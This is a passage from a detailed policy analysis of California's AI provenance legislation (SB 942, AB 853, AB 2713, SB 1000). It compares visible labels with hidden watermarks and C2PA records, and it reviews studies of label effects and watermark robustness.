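Under the September 2025 amendments, a platform could let users inspect provenance data in three ways, one of which was to let them download the content itself. Copyright owners told Wicks privately that this would encourage piracy, according to the California Legislature's April 2026 analysis for an Assembly committee. The risk was probably modest, because platforms could choose one of the other two methods.

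Wicks responded with AB 2713, which began in February 2026 as a placeholder about court pleadings, according to the bill history in CalMatters (2026). A later version would have raised the Act's civil penalty from $5,000 to $5,500, but the April amendments replaced that proposal with changes to the platform duties. The Recording Industry Association of America, which had opposed AB 853, supported the new bill, as did the Motion Picture Association. Nobody registered opposition. The Assembly passed the bill 74–0 in May, and the Senate passed it 40–0 on August 27. The Assembly accepted the Senate's amendments 78–0 the next day.

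The California Assembly's *AB 2713 (Wicks)* (2026), a floor analysis, explains that the bill replaces platforms' download option with one that lets users download the provenance data instead of the content it belongs to. The data has to be in a format that people can't easily attach to unrelated content. Otherwise, someone could attach the record from a genuine flood photograph to a fake one. Platforms can still display the data themselves or link to a website that does.

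The enacted text, as reproduced by GovBuddy, makes several other changes:

- **Data stored elsewhere.** Platforms must look for provenance data that is "otherwise associated with" content, as well as data in or attached to the file. This seems to cover a C2PA manifest that a platform can find in an online repository by reading an invisible watermark.
- **What the notice means.** The interface must reliably indicate whether provenance data or a signature "identifies the content as" AI-generated, substantially altered by AI, or captured by a device. The platform reports what the data indicates and doesn't have to decide whether it is true. An April draft had instead required the interface to indicate whether the content was AI-generated, which a platform often can't know.
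- **Downloads.** The ban on knowingly stripping data now also covers content that users download from the platform.
- **Personal information.** The disclosure duties do not require a platform to keep personal information, display it or let users download it.
- **Standards.** Platforms can ignore data that is "not compliant or interoperable" with a standards body's widely adopted specifications. The official digest mentions only compliance. The extra words suggest that a platform must also handle data in another format if it works with a recognised one.

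The rule on downloads closes a gap in AB 853, which protected data only in content "uploaded or distributed on" a platform. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, argued that labels fail "at the point of greatest exposure", when content leaves the place where someone made it and starts to circulate. If the shop owner's neighbour saves her flood photograph from the social network to post elsewhere, the network must not knowingly remove the phone's record from his copy. If he took a screenshot instead, it would still lack the record.

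AB 2713 has no urgency clause, so it takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day the platform section becomes operative. Platforms will therefore never have to follow AB 853's original version of that section.

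## The 2026 approach: SB 1000 relies on hidden data in a common format

SB 942 arguably let a provider comply by using a private watermark that only its own tool could read, but AB 853 required platforms to look only for data that followed a standards body's specifications. Senator Becker introduced SB 1000 in February 2026, partly to make the two rules match. The bill keeps the hidden mark and the free checking tool, pushes providers towards formats that other companies' software can read, and ends the duty to offer users a visible label.

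### Becker's case for a common format

Becker worried mainly that marks might never reach the people who see the content. In a statement printed in an April 2026 analysis for a California Senate committee, he warned of a "fragmented ecosystem" in which platforms do not read new kinds of mark and so never pass the information on.

This problem was only a few months old. The Senate introduced the limit to standard-compliant data when it amended AB 853 in 2025, according to a California Legislature floor analysis.

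The legislature could have gone back to the bill's earlier rule, which covered any machine-readable data, but platforms would then have needed a separate detector for every provider's watermark. Some providers would have been reluctant to share their detectors, because an attacker with a copy can keep editing a picture until the detector no longer finds the watermark. A common format avoids this, but anyone who invents a better watermark has to make it work with an existing standard or wait for the industry to accept a new one. That is somewhat at odds with the findings at the start of SB 1000, in which the legislature says the law needs to be "adaptive and technologically agnostic".

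Becker also argued that marking technology had changed since 2024, so SB 942 no longer described the leading methods accurately. He didn't name the methods, but one that fits is a C2PA manifest stored in an online repository, which software finds by reading a watermark. SB 942 defined provenance data as data embedded in the content or included in its metadata, which arguably excludes a manifest stored on a server.

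He also says in his statement that some marks cannot yet withstand compression, added noise, file conversion or forgery. That is a better reason to avoid writing one method into the statute than to rely more heavily on hidden marks, since those are the ones that compression and conversion damage.

Senator Josh Becker also wanted the Act to fit with rules abroad. In August, his office described SB 1000 as strengthening interoperability with emerging international standards. The same announcement quotes the chairs of the European working group on marking AI content, who said before SB 1000 passed that their rules were already aligned with the Act, so the two systems can't have been very different. But the European Union's AI Act calls for interoperable marks, which SB 942 did not, and SB 1000 brings California closer to Europe on that point.

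### The two texts compared

The table compares the enacted texts of SB 942, as published by the California Legislature, and SB 1000, as reproduced by CalMatters. It covers only the hidden mark and the tool. SB 1000 also extends the law to smaller providers and changes the rules on licensees, exemptions and pending lawsuits.

| Subject | SB 942 (2024) | SB 1000 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance data | Data in the content or its metadata, there to verify authenticity, origin or history | Information about origin and history, in a format that follows or works with a standards body's widely adopted specifications |
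| Content that needs a hidden mark | AI-generated content "created by" the provider's system | Content that the system created or altered, except by minor modification |
| Details in the mark | Provider, system name and version number, time and date, unique identifier | The same, with "version information" in place of the number, plus whether the system created or altered the content |
| Limits on the marking duty | Details only as far as "technically feasible and reasonable"; durability only as far as technically feasible | The whole duty applies only as far as technically feasible |
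| Durability | Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove | Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with |
| Standards | "Consistent with widely accepted industry standards" | "Compliant or interoperable with widely recognized industry standards" |
| The free tool | AI detection tool | Disclosure verification tool, which a third party may supply |
| Alterations the tool must help people check for | All | All except minor modifications |
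| Reasons for limiting access to the tool | Risks to the AI system's security or integrity | The same, plus malicious use of the tool |
| Personal details found in a file | The tool never shows personal provenance data | The tool shows personal information only if the person has expressly consented |

The new definition of provenance data has effects throughout the Act because other terms depend on it. For example, the tool has to show system provenance data, which is a kind of provenance data. If a provider stores extra details in a private format, those details no longer count as provenance data, so the tool doesn't have to show them.

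The definition no longer mentions where the data must be, so a manifest on a server can now qualify. The tool may not have to show it, however, because that duty still covers only data detected "in the content". AB 2713 dealt with the same problem for platforms by adding data "otherwise associated with" content, but SB 1000 has no such phrase for providers' tools.

The definition of provenance data also has an "and" where SB 942 had an "or". On a strict reading, provenance data must cover both origin and history, which would exclude a watermark that only names the image generator. A court probably wouldn't require both, since a newly made picture has no history to report.

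### Did SB 942 already require standards?

Becker's earlier bill, SB 942, required the latent disclosure to be "consistent with widely accepted industry standards". His statement was therefore wrong to say that the bill did not require the embedded information to be consistent or interoperable with widely adopted standards. The legislature's analyses from April, May and June 2026 all printed the statement without a correction.

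He was right about interoperability, though. A mark can be consistent with a standard even if software built for that standard can't read it. A provider could have argued that its private watermark met the 2024 test because it was as durable as other leading companies' watermarks or didn't conflict with any published specification. Under SB 1000, the provider must show that the mark complies with a recognised standard or is interoperable with one. A company could still use its own watermark if, for example, standard software can follow it to a C2PA manifest.

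The bill Becker introduced in February would have weakened the standards rule. It would have accepted a mark that did not follow industry standards as long as the provider's own tool could detect it, which would have allowed the kind of private mark he was worried about. The March 26 amendments restored a standards requirement for every mark, in the stronger form "compliant or interoperable".

Even the enacted wording does not quite match the platform duty. Providers must follow "widely recognized industry standards", whereas platforms need only read data that fits specifications adopted by a standards-setting body. If one company controls a watermark format and many others license it, the format might be widely recognized even though no such body has adopted it. A provider could then comply by using a format that platforms are free to ignore. According to the April analysis, the new definition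 is meant to align the two duties, but it applies to "provenance data", a term the marking duty doesn't use. A provider that attaches C2PA manifests probably satisfies both tests, so the risk is mostly for marks that work in some other way.

### Which edits need a mark

SB 942 left it unclear whether a genuine photograph needed a hidden mark after someone edited it with AI. SB 1000 settles this by covering content that the system "created or altered, except by minor modification". The minor modifications are adjusting brightness, contrast or colour; sharpening; saturating; scaling; cropping; resizing a file or converting it to another format; and denoising and removing background noise in audio.

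A newspaper's picture editor might ask an AI editing service to crop a lamp post from the edge of a real photograph of the flooded street. Under SB 942, the service's tool had to let people check for that alteration, and the service arguably had to add a hidden mark too. SB 1000 requires neither. This seems sensible, because an AI notice on a cropped news photograph would make readers doubt it for no good reason.

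The exemption also covers misleading crops. If the editor cuts off the dry half of the street, the flood looks much worse, but the service still doesn't have to mark the picture. However, some AI systems respond to an editing request by regenerating the entire picture, with small changes throughout. The result may look like a crop, but the system has arguably created a new image, which would need a mark.

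Cropping can also damage an existing mark. If the camera attached a C2PA manifest to the photograph, the manifest contains a hash of the original file, which the cropped version no longer matches. The service could fix this by adding a new signed manifest that records the crop, but SB 1000 does not require it to. The Act's ban on knowingly stripping provenance data applies only to large online platforms.

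Now suppose the picture editor asks the service to replace the pale sky with storm clouds. That edit is not on the list, so the service must add a hidden mark recording, besides the usual details, that the system altered the picture rather than created it. A reader can learn this by putting the file through the verification tool. Under SB 942, she might have seen the same result for this photograph as for a wholly artificial picture of a flood. She still can't learn from the required details that only the sky is false, because SB 1000 did not bring back the 2024 proposal to identify the AI-made parts.

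The new detail is slightly ambiguous. A mark must convey "whether the GenAI system created or altered the content", which a provider could try to read as a single yes-or-no question. That reading makes little sense because the answer would be yes for every file that needs a mark.

If the picture editor keeps the original sky but has the service turn it from blue to a smoky orange, the street may seem to be near a wildfire. The service can argue that this needs no mark because it only changes colour. Removing a speck of dust from the same photograph needs a mark, because retouching isn't on the list of exempt edits. The list sorts edits by technique, which software can check, not by whether they change what a viewer would believe.

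Some of the techniques are also hard to define. "Scaling" might include AI enlargement that adds made-up features to a blurred face. Someone could describe the booing in a recording of a speech as background noise. CITED, AB 853's sponsor, broadly supported the exemption but asked in the spring for more specific descriptions. The June amendments narrowed "resizing" and "format conversions" to file resizing and file format conversions, and deleted "resampling", but did not define any of the techniques.

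WITNESS (2026), a civil society group that helps people record and verify evidence of real events, supported SB 1000 in an August 17 letter to Becker but also recommended an amendment on minor modifications such as cropping and resizing. The Assembly amended the bill four days later but did not change the list of minor modifications.

Platforms have to apply a different test to edits. AB 853 required them to indicate when AI generated or "substantially altered" content, but did not define "substantially". Replacing the sky probably counts, but removing the speck of dust probably doesn't. If AI removed only the speck, the provider would have to mark the photograph and the platform would have to make the data available, but the platform might not have to tell viewers that AI had substantially altered the photograph.

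### When a mark is not technically feasible

SB 942 required providers to include a hidden mark, and feasibility limited only the details it carried and how durable it had to be. SB 1000 qualifies the whole duty with "to the extent it is technically feasible", so a provider can argue that a particular file can't carry any mark. A half-second sound effect, for example, may be too short for a watermark, and if the user's software accepts only raw audio, there may be nowhere to attach a signed record.

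Two summaries understate this change. The California Legislature's June analysis for an Assembly committee presents it as a clarification, and *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists embedding marks "to the extent technically feasible" as unchanged.

SB 1000 is also stricter because it removes the word "reasonable". Under SB 942, a provider could have argued that including the system's version was unreasonable if it required an expensive rebuild of its software. Now the provider has to show that including the version is not technically feasible. The phrase "to the extent" suggests that a provider that can't meet one requirement must still meet the others. This is likely to come up often with durability, since no known watermark resists every attack.

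The June amendments removed the definition of "latent", so a provider might argue that a visible caption now qualifies as a "latent disclosure", which the old definition ruled out. The argument is weak, because "latent" ordinarily means hidden and the bill's findings contrast "manifest and latent provenance information". The missing definition also affects makers of cameras and phones, because their duty uses the same term.

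### The disclosure verification tool

"Disclosure verification tool" is a more accurate name than "AI detection tool" because the tool reads marks that providers have embedded. The old name suggests software that estimates from a picture's content whether it is artificial, which is what many of SB 942's critics feared. SB 942 already required providers to embed a mark for the tool to find, so the Center for AI and Digital Policy overstated SB 1000's effect when it wrote that the new name, together with other changes, moved the law from "passive detection to active and embedded disclosure".

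Allowing third-party tools is a bigger practical change. A provider can now comply by directing users to someone else's tool, as long as that tool meets all the Act's requirements, works with the provider's marks, and is clearly accessible from the provider's AI system. SB 942 allowed this at most by implication. With a common format, many providers could share one tool. The shop owner who doubted the picture of her street could then upload it once, instead of guessing which company's tool to try. But SB 1000 still lets each provider offer a tool that recognises only its own output.

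A provider that relies on an outside tool can also fall out of compliance because of what the tool's operator does. If the operator starts charging users or selling their data, the tool no longer complies with the Act, and neither does a provider that offers no other tool.

#### Names in files

SB 1000 lets the tool show personal information if the person it concerns has expressly agreed to include it in the file. Before agreeing, the person must receive a notice explaining what the tool may show and that the information cannot be removed from copies already in circulation. The April analysis gives attribution as the reason. For instance, an illustrator who uses AI to fill in backgrounds may want her name to stay with the finished picture.

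It isn't clear how the tool would know she had agreed. She gives her consent when she makes the file, but another company may run the tool that later reads it. The Act does not require the file to record her consent, so a cautious operator might hide every name it finds. SB 1000 also removed AB 853's exception for information inside a digital signature, so a photojournalist who signs her pictures now needs to give the same formal consent before a provider's tool can show her name.

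The change does not solve the older problem with unique identifiers that a provider can trace to an account. The definition of personal information comes from California's consumer privacy law and includes identifiers that someone could reasonably link to a particular person, so the tool may still have to hide these unique identifiers.

#### Data about the people who use the tool

SB 1000 bars a provider from collecting, using, keeping, selling or sharing personal information from the tool's users, or from the files they submit, beyond what is "strictly necessary to comply" with the Act. The only exception is for contacting users who have agreed to be contacted.

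TechNet, which had led the opposition to SB 942, took a "support if amended" position on SB 1000. It praised the emphasis on hidden marks but objected to this restriction. It argued that the restriction covered "limited operational data needed to maintain and improve disclosure tools" and left providers too dependent on users' feedback. TechNet also requested two other changes, concerning business customers and licensees.

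The objection is partly right. A provider can still count failed checks or record which file formats cause errors, because these records need not identify anyone. SB 1000 also dropped SB 942's separate rule against keeping submitted files for longer than necessary, so a provider may now be able to keep a picture of an empty street to test its software. But it can't keep a photograph of somebody's face for that purpose unless the Act makes that strictly necessary.

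The restriction causes more trouble when a provider wants to prevent misuse of the tool. Someone trying to remove a watermark can edit the picture, upload it, and repeat until the tool finds nothing. To detect this, the provider has to link the uploads to one person, perhaps by account or internet address. The Act allows providers to limit access to prevent malicious use but does not require them to, so the data needed to enforce those limits may not be "strictly necessary to comply". An express exception for security records would have solved this problem without letting providers keep people's photographs for product development. TechNet objected to the restriction, but the legislature left it unchanged.

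A related rule may reach much further than the legislature intended. A provider may not require more personal information for access to its AI system or verification tool than is strictly necessary to comply with the Act. Taken literally, this could stop an image generator from requiring an email address to open an account, since the Act doesn't call for one. The March version tied the rule to the consent process for putting names in files, and the June amendments broadened the wording. A court might read the rule narrowly because it appears in the section on that tool, but the rule also mentions the AI system.

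### From February to September 2026

Becker introduced SB 1000 on February 9 without an outside sponsor, and it contained an urgency clause from the start. A Senate committee approved it 8 to 1 on April 13, according to CalMatters' bill history, and the full Senate passed it 33 to 1 on May 19. The urgency clause meant the bill needed 27 votes there, according to the Legislature's May floor analysis.

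The version the Senate passed was much closer to SB 942 than the final law was. It required hidden marks only in content that an AI system had created, and it kept the 2024 wording on what was feasible and reasonable. The June 9 amendments, adopted after the bill had reached the Assembly, extended the duty to altered content, applied the feasibility limit to the whole duty and expressly allowed third-party tools. The Assembly's privacy committee approved this version 15–0 on June 16, and its appropriations committee approved it 10–0 on July 1.

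The bill was ready for a final Assembly vote on July 2, a month before the Act became operative, but the Assembly did not hold that vote until late August. On August 21, the Assembly voted 55 to 17 to suspend a procedural rule and amended the bill again. These amendments mostly dealt with licensees, exemptions and enforcement. They also delayed until 2029 a requirement, added in June, that the hidden mark indicate whether the AI system mainly serves as assistive technology.

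The Assembly passed the bill 72 to 0 on August 25, and the Senate accepted the changes 40 to 0 two days later. The legislature's analyses from April to August list no organisation that opposed it.

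## Whether users should be offered a visible label

SB 942 required large AI providers to let users add a visible label, or manifest disclosure, to any picture they made or altered with the provider's system. SB 1000 ended that requirement but did not ban such labels. Providers can still offer them, and users can still type "made with AI" across a picture themselves. But users are no longer guaranteed the option of a label that meets legal standards for clarity and durability.

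Nobody defended the visible-label option when Senator Becker presented SB 1000 to the Assembly's privacy committee on June 16, 2026. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Becker did not mention the option's removal, a lobbyist for Google and Adobe spoke in support of the bill, and no legislator asked a question. CITED, which had sponsored AB 853, had objected to the removal in writing.

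### What viewers infer from a missing label

Becker's main objection to visible labels, in a statement that the California Legislature printed in its April 2026 analysis, was that they could send a "binary signal implying that unlabeled content is authentic and labeled content is suspect". Both inferences can be wrong. The AI-generated picture of the flooded shopping street had no label because its maker declined one, while a labelled picture might be an honest illustration of a real flood.

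This argument works better against an optional label than a compulsory one. If every AI system had to label its pictures, a missing label would be weak evidence that a picture was real. Under SB 942, it might only mean that the user had declined the label, that the AI system was too small for the law to cover, or that someone had cropped the picture.

However, the same argument applies to the notices that the legislature kept, which large platforms must show from 2027. If a feed shows an AI notice on only some pictures, viewers may draw the same conclusion about the rest. Platforms must also identify pictures captured by a camera, which should help eventually, but most genuine pictures will have no record of their origin for years. The legislature can reasonably answer that a platform's notice reports data that software has read from the file, whereas anyone can copy a visible label.

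### Faked labels and child-abuse investigations

The April analysis mentions concerns that visible labels would be "easy to spoof" and could confuse users. But spoofing a label doesn't require a provider's labelling option. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph of a flood can write "AI-generated" in the corner with a basic photo editor, as he could before SB 942.

The objection is stronger if official labels teach people to trust labels in general, because a forged one would then be more convincing. There is some evidence that forged warnings work. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports Hameleers and Marquart's finding that maliciously applied misinformation labels can make authentic content less credible. Hidden marks can mislead in the same way. The California Legislature's June analysis repeated its 2024 warning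 that someone can give a real photograph an AI watermark by running it through an AI system.

ForensicVB LLC, one of two organisations that had registered support for SB 1000 by the April hearing, argued in a letter that a visible AI label can delay decisions at the start of an investigation and draw police resources away from urgent cases of child sexual abuse. It cited unnamed reports that offenders on the dark web were labelling real abuse material as AI-generated in the hope that investigators would look at other files first.

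If this is happening, it is a serious problem, but it has little to do with the option in SB 942. The offenders in ForensicVB's example add the labels themselves, to material that no AI system made, so removing a provider's duty to offer labels would not stop them. It would help only if widespread official labels made investigators more likely to believe a false one, and the letter gave no evidence of that. The example is a good reason for police not to rely on visible labels when deciding which cases are urgent.

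TechNet called the visible labelling requirements "unfeasible". This is hard to accept for pictures, since adding a line of text is easy. Labelling a short sound clip is more awkward, because the label might have to be spoken. Cropping can also remove any visible label, but SB 942 required labels to be durable only as far as was technically feasible.

### When the label and the hidden data disagree

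The legislature gave another reason for concern about visible labels in SB 1000's opening findings, reproduced by CalMatters. It declared that conflicts between manifest and latent information damage trust in the content's provenance and in the people or institutions the content shows.

SB 942's wording could have caused such a conflict. The optional label could be used on content that an AI system had created or altered, but it had to identify all of it as "AI-generated". If the newspaper's picture editor had used it on the real photograph whose sky she replaced with storm clouds, readers would have seen "AI-generated" on a mostly genuine photograph. SB 1000's new hidden mark has to record that the system altered the picture rather than created it. If the legislature had kept the old label and added the new mark, a reader who checked the photograph could have found two conflicting descriptions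 of it.

The legislature could have fixed this by changing a few words. A bill that the Washington House of Representatives passed in February 2026 would have let the label identify content as "AI-generated or AI-modified". Dropping the option may make contradictory labels less common, but SB 1000 has no rule against them, so a provider or user can still add one.

### CITED's defence and the Washington law

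CITED argued that a visible label is still the easiest way for ordinary people to find out quickly where content came from. It accepted that labels might mislead people, but thought their usefulness outweighed that risk "in the vast majority of use cases".

Speed is a strong argument for a visible label. The shop owner who doubted the picture of her street had to save it, find a checking tool and upload the file. With a label, she would have had her answer at a glance, whether the picture was on any website, in a private message or on a printed page. Platform notices will reach many people from 2027, but they will not appear on small websites or in print.

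CITED also said it was encouraged that Washington had adopted House Bill 1170, which it described as mirroring the Act, "including the aforementioned manifest disclosures". That was true of the version that the Washington House passed by 56 votes to 37 on February 13, 2026. But the state Senate removed the visible label option before passing the bill 46 to 3 on March 4, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report E2SHB 1170* (2026). The Senate also removed the free checking tool and the detailed requirements for a hidden disclosure. The House passed the amended bill on March 11, and Governor Bob Ferguson signed it on March 24, almost three weeks before California's April hearing.

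The final law, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026), applies from February 1, 2027 to AI systems with more than 1,000,000 monthly users. Providers must include provenance data in images, video and audio "to the extent commercially and technically reasonable". The data may be in the content itself or in its metadata, and using a common standard such as C2PA satisfies the requirement that the data be difficult to remove. Providers do not have to offer users a visible label.

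Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots* (2026) was also partly wrong about the final version. It correctly reported that a watermark or embedded data could meet the labeling requirement, but it also reported that companies had to offer detection tools, a requirement the Senate had removed.

Washington's example therefore does not support CITED, which cited it in defence of the label, but it isn't strong evidence for Becker either. The Senate removed the checking tool along with the label, so it seems to have wanted a simpler law in general. According to Washington Retail's *AI bills signed into law as Olympia’s focus on artificial intelligence grows* (2026), the trade association moved from opposing the bill to being neutral after business groups, including TechNet, worked on it with its sponsor, Representative Clyde Shavers. Opponents in Washington had also argued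 that California was already reconsidering the law the bill was based on.

### Who would have chosen a label?

An optional label does little against deliberate deception, because people like the man who made the flooded street picture will turn it down.

Honest users also have reasons to decline a visible label. The paper *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust, whether or not participants already suspected it. In another study, 565 people liked identical paintings less, and rated them lower for beauty, novelty and meaning, when researchers presented them as AI-generated. An illustrator who labels her work could therefore lose customers to a competitor who uses the same software but doesn't label the results.

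The option was probably most useful for preventing confusion when a picture was later reposted. Suppose an artist makes a picture of a flooded street for a climate campaign and labels it. A month later, a stranger mistakenly reposts it as news. The label stays on the picture, even in a screenshot, unless he crops it out. If it's still there, it helps people who have never seen the campaign, and would do so even if the stranger were dishonest. SB 942's duties applied for only 59 days, so there was little time to learn how often users would choose a label or how often it would prevent this kind of confusion.

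Partial labelling also has a drawback. WITNESS warned Becker that if some AI content has clear marks and other content has none, the public will learn that "markings are not a reliable signal at all". WITNESS was defending the rules for businesses that license AI systems, and its letter did not discuss the optional visible label. But a label that users can decline also leaves some AI content marked and some unmarked.

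California legislators were still open to requiring visible disclosure in other settings. At the June hearing, the committee also considered SB 1050, on advertisements with realistic AI-generated performers, and SB 1146, on health advertisements that use AI to depict a doctor or other health care provider. Both would require the advertiser to disclose the use of AI, so someone selling a dubious weight-loss supplement could not opt out. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, supported SB 1050 because she wanted to know whether she was looking at a real person.

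TechNet opposed SB 1050 unless the legislature amended it. Its representative, Robert Boykin, argued that "when labels appear everywhere, consumers learn to ignore the ones that actually matter". This argument is plausible for a label on every advertisement with a synthetic figure in the background, but less plausible for a label that few people would choose to add.

### What experiments have found

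Most research on AI labels tests labels that researchers or platforms apply. None of the experiments described here tested California's arrangement, in which the person who made the content decides whether to label it, but they can still show how viewers react to a label.

CITED's basic claim that labels tell people where content came from is well supported. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that Gamage and colleagues compared ten label designs and found that every one led participants to believe the content was AI-generated or edited, though how much participants trusted the label depended on its design. Another study found that people correctly associate "AI Generated" with AI content but take "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them.

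It is less clear that labels help people judge whether a claim is true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested this with 1,354 people, about half in the United States and half in the European Union. Each participant saw the same 24 simulated social media posts and said whether they believed each post's claim. The posts paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made pictures, with six posts for each combination. One group saw no labels, another saw "AI-Generated" in the corner of every AI picture, and the last saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

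The researchers compared the group without labels with the two other groups combined:

| Type of post | Effect of labels on correct judgements | Side it helps |
|---|---|---|
| False claim with an AI-generated picture | Increase, from 82.1% to 84.9% | CITED |
| True claim with an AI-generated picture | Decrease | Becker |
| False claim with a human-made picture | Decrease | Becker |
| True claim with a human-made picture | No significant difference | Neither |

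The benefit was real but small, at about three more correct answers per hundred judgements of false posts with AI pictures. The pattern suggests that participants treated the label as a judgement of whether the claim was true, although it only indicated that the picture was made with AI. A false story with a real photograph, perhaps an old one from a different flood, became more believable because it had no label.

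The study also measured how well participants could tell true claims from false ones. The score, d′ = z(H) − z(FA), compares the share of true claims a participant believed (H) with the share of false claims they believed (FA), after converting both to positions on a normal curve. A score of zero means the participant believed both kinds equally often. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, so labels made participants very slightly worse overall, and the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

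The experiment had equal numbers of each kind of post, so the harm to judgements of true claims with AI pictures counted as much as the benefit for false ones. The researchers had to rewrite captions to create those true posts because they could not find enough suitable examples on fact-checking websites. If false claims are much more common than true ones among realistic AI news pictures on a real platform, labels could do more good there than the overall score suggests.

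The same team ran five focus groups with 18 people before the survey. Participants doubted that labelling would work well in practice but still thought it useful for recognising AI pictures and avoiding deception. This supports CITED's argument that people want labels, though labels may not improve their judgement.

#### Trust in accurate content

Other studies support Becker's worry that people distrust labelled content even when it is accurate. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a survey experiment with a large, nationally representative sample of UK adults. A label lowered the perceived accuracy of text, with no significant difference between one-sided and balanced texts. But the label had "limited broader effects", in the words of the paper's full title, so the result is also a reason not to exaggerate the harm. The Act does not cover text, and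 people may respond differently to pictures.

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles, presented as written by either AI or a person. The AI description reduced trust only when participants thought they were looking at a mix of AI-written and human-written profiles. An optional label appears in that kind of mix, so users who honestly choose it could face the full loss of trust.

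#### Credibility of unlabelled content

The strongest evidence that unlabelled items gain credibility comes from research on misinformation warnings. Pennycook and colleagues found that when some posts had warnings, people trusted the others more, apparently because they assumed a fact-checker had approved them. They called this the "implied truth effect". The EEG paper reports that the effect remains even after researchers explain how the labelling policy works. If AI labels behave the same way, a provider could not solve Becker's problem by telling viewers that labels are optional.

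The evidence for AI labels themselves is more mixed. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, false claims with unlabelled human-made pictures became more believable, as Becker feared, but true claims with such pictures did not become measurably more believable. The size of the effect under SB 942 would also have depended on how many people chose the label. If almost nobody had chosen it, viewers would have had little reason to infer anything from its absence, but it would also have informed few people.

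#### Sharing

There is less evidence that AI labels stop people from spreading content. Gamage and colleagues found that the labels they tested did not affect engagement, and Li and Yang, who studied text, found no significant effect on intentions to share. According to the EEG paper, warnings that a claim is disputed modestly reduce intentions to share, but those warnings indicate that something may be false rather than just how it was made, which is all an AI label discloses. These results make it seem less likely that visible labels would slow the spread of fakes, though CITED's case for labels rested on informing viewers, not on changing what they share.

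## Whether hidden data survives and reaches the viewer

Users are no longer guaranteed the option of a visible label, so people who see an AI-generated picture in a feed will mostly depend on hidden data to learn what it is. The provider has to add the data, the data has to survive editing and upload, the platform has to read it and show a notice, and the viewer has to look at the notice. A suspicious viewer can also upload the picture to a checking tool, but that tool needs the hidden data too. Researchers and journalists tested most of these steps in 2025 and 2026 and found losses at each one they tested.

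### How many generators add a mark

In early 2025, before the Act applied, most of the popular image generators added no adequate mark that software could read. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used systems and found adequate machine-readable marking in 19 (38%). Only 8% had adequate visible labels for deepfakes.

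The survey counted systems, not pictures, so the share of AI pictures with a mark may have been far higher than 38% if the 19 systems that added one included those that make most AI pictures. But someone who wanted to avoid a mark had 31 other well-known systems to choose from.

Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that providers have mixed incentives. Many customers want pictures with no visible or hidden trace of AI. But a company that trains AI models benefits from being able to recognise AI-made content, because models trained on too much of it tend to get worse.

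Several large companies have since started marking more of their output. In March 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that Meta did not seem to attach C2PA records to pictures and videos made on meta.ai, although Meta sits on the C2PA steering committee. By July, Meta was putting an invisible watermark called Content Seal in every picture from its new generator, Muse Image. OpenAI adopted Google's SynthID watermark the same year, according to EBU Spotlight (2026), a European Broadcasting Union site. In August, Indicator reported that some providers had not publicly committed to watermarking until the Californian and European rules took effect, which suggests the laws made some difference.

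Adoption may have risen again since the summer tests, because the European Union gave systems already on the market until December 2, 2026 to mark their output (*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*).

### Attached records rarely survive an upload

Recompressing a picture breaks the match between a C2PA record and its file, even if nobody can see the difference. Many platforms also discard metadata altogether, partly to save bandwidth and protect users' privacy.

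In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with a C2PA record attached, to eight platforms using their default settings. None of them kept the record or let users see it, according to the AI Incident Database. The newspaper tested only one video, but a platform usually processes similar uploads in much the same way, so another video would probably have had the same result.

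Few of the pictures that people want to check have such a record. Uravation, a Japanese company, analysed 31,734 results from its online image checker, according to Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割 Uravation調査* (2026). C2PA data was present in 5.8% of the images, and 87.3% had no record of AI generation, photography or editing. Users chose what to upload, so these figures don't describe the internet as a whole. They also don't distinguish pictures that had lost a record from those that never had one.

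So many records are missing that a viewer can infer almost nothing from a picture's lack of one. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* argues that a checker could treat a missing record as suspicious only if nearly all content, including genuine photographs, had one.

The records that do survive are valuable, though, because they identify many AI images that a check of appearance alone would miss. Uravation's checker also estimates from a picture's appearance whether AI made it. Among images with records identifying them as AI-generated, only 39.9% scored 70 or more on this estimate, the level the company treats as a high likelihood of AI.

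### Watermarks last longer, but cropping can destroy them

A watermark can outlast the metadata, but it weakens gradually as the picture changes, until the detector can no longer tell it from chance.

Reuters tested Meta's checking tool in July 2026 with 40 pictures from Muse Image, according to the version of its story on GDN Online. The tool recognised all 40 originals but missed 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size. Because the test used only 40 pictures, the true failure rate for such crops could plausibly be from about 40% to 70%. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that the watermark was designed to withstand common edits but could be lost in a heavy crop.

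Published figures for other watermarks look much better. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a review of security threats, lists robustness of over 99% against common edits for Google's SynthID-Image, and over 90% for Stable Signature even after a crop that removes 90% of the picture. These figures don't show that Meta's watermark is far worse, because the tests used different pictures and edits. Inventors also usually choose their own test conditions, which is why *Watermarks and Fingerprints* compared 25 configurations of image watermarks under the same 32 routine changes.

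Even a strong watermark can be lost or missed. EBU Spotlight found that SynthID's detector missed a Google AI image in a photograph of a screen. AI editing damages watermarks more than ordinary processing does because it can rebuild large parts of a picture, and *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) recommends using it to stress-test any mark embedded in the content. The Act partly allows for this by requiring a provider to add its own mark when its system makes more than a minor modification, so a picture that loses its original mark may still gain a new one.

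These tests mostly concern ordinary handling rather than deliberate attacks. The 2026 security review concludes that no watermark is secure against a determined attacker with full knowledge of how it works.

| What happens | Signed record in the metadata | Invisible watermark |
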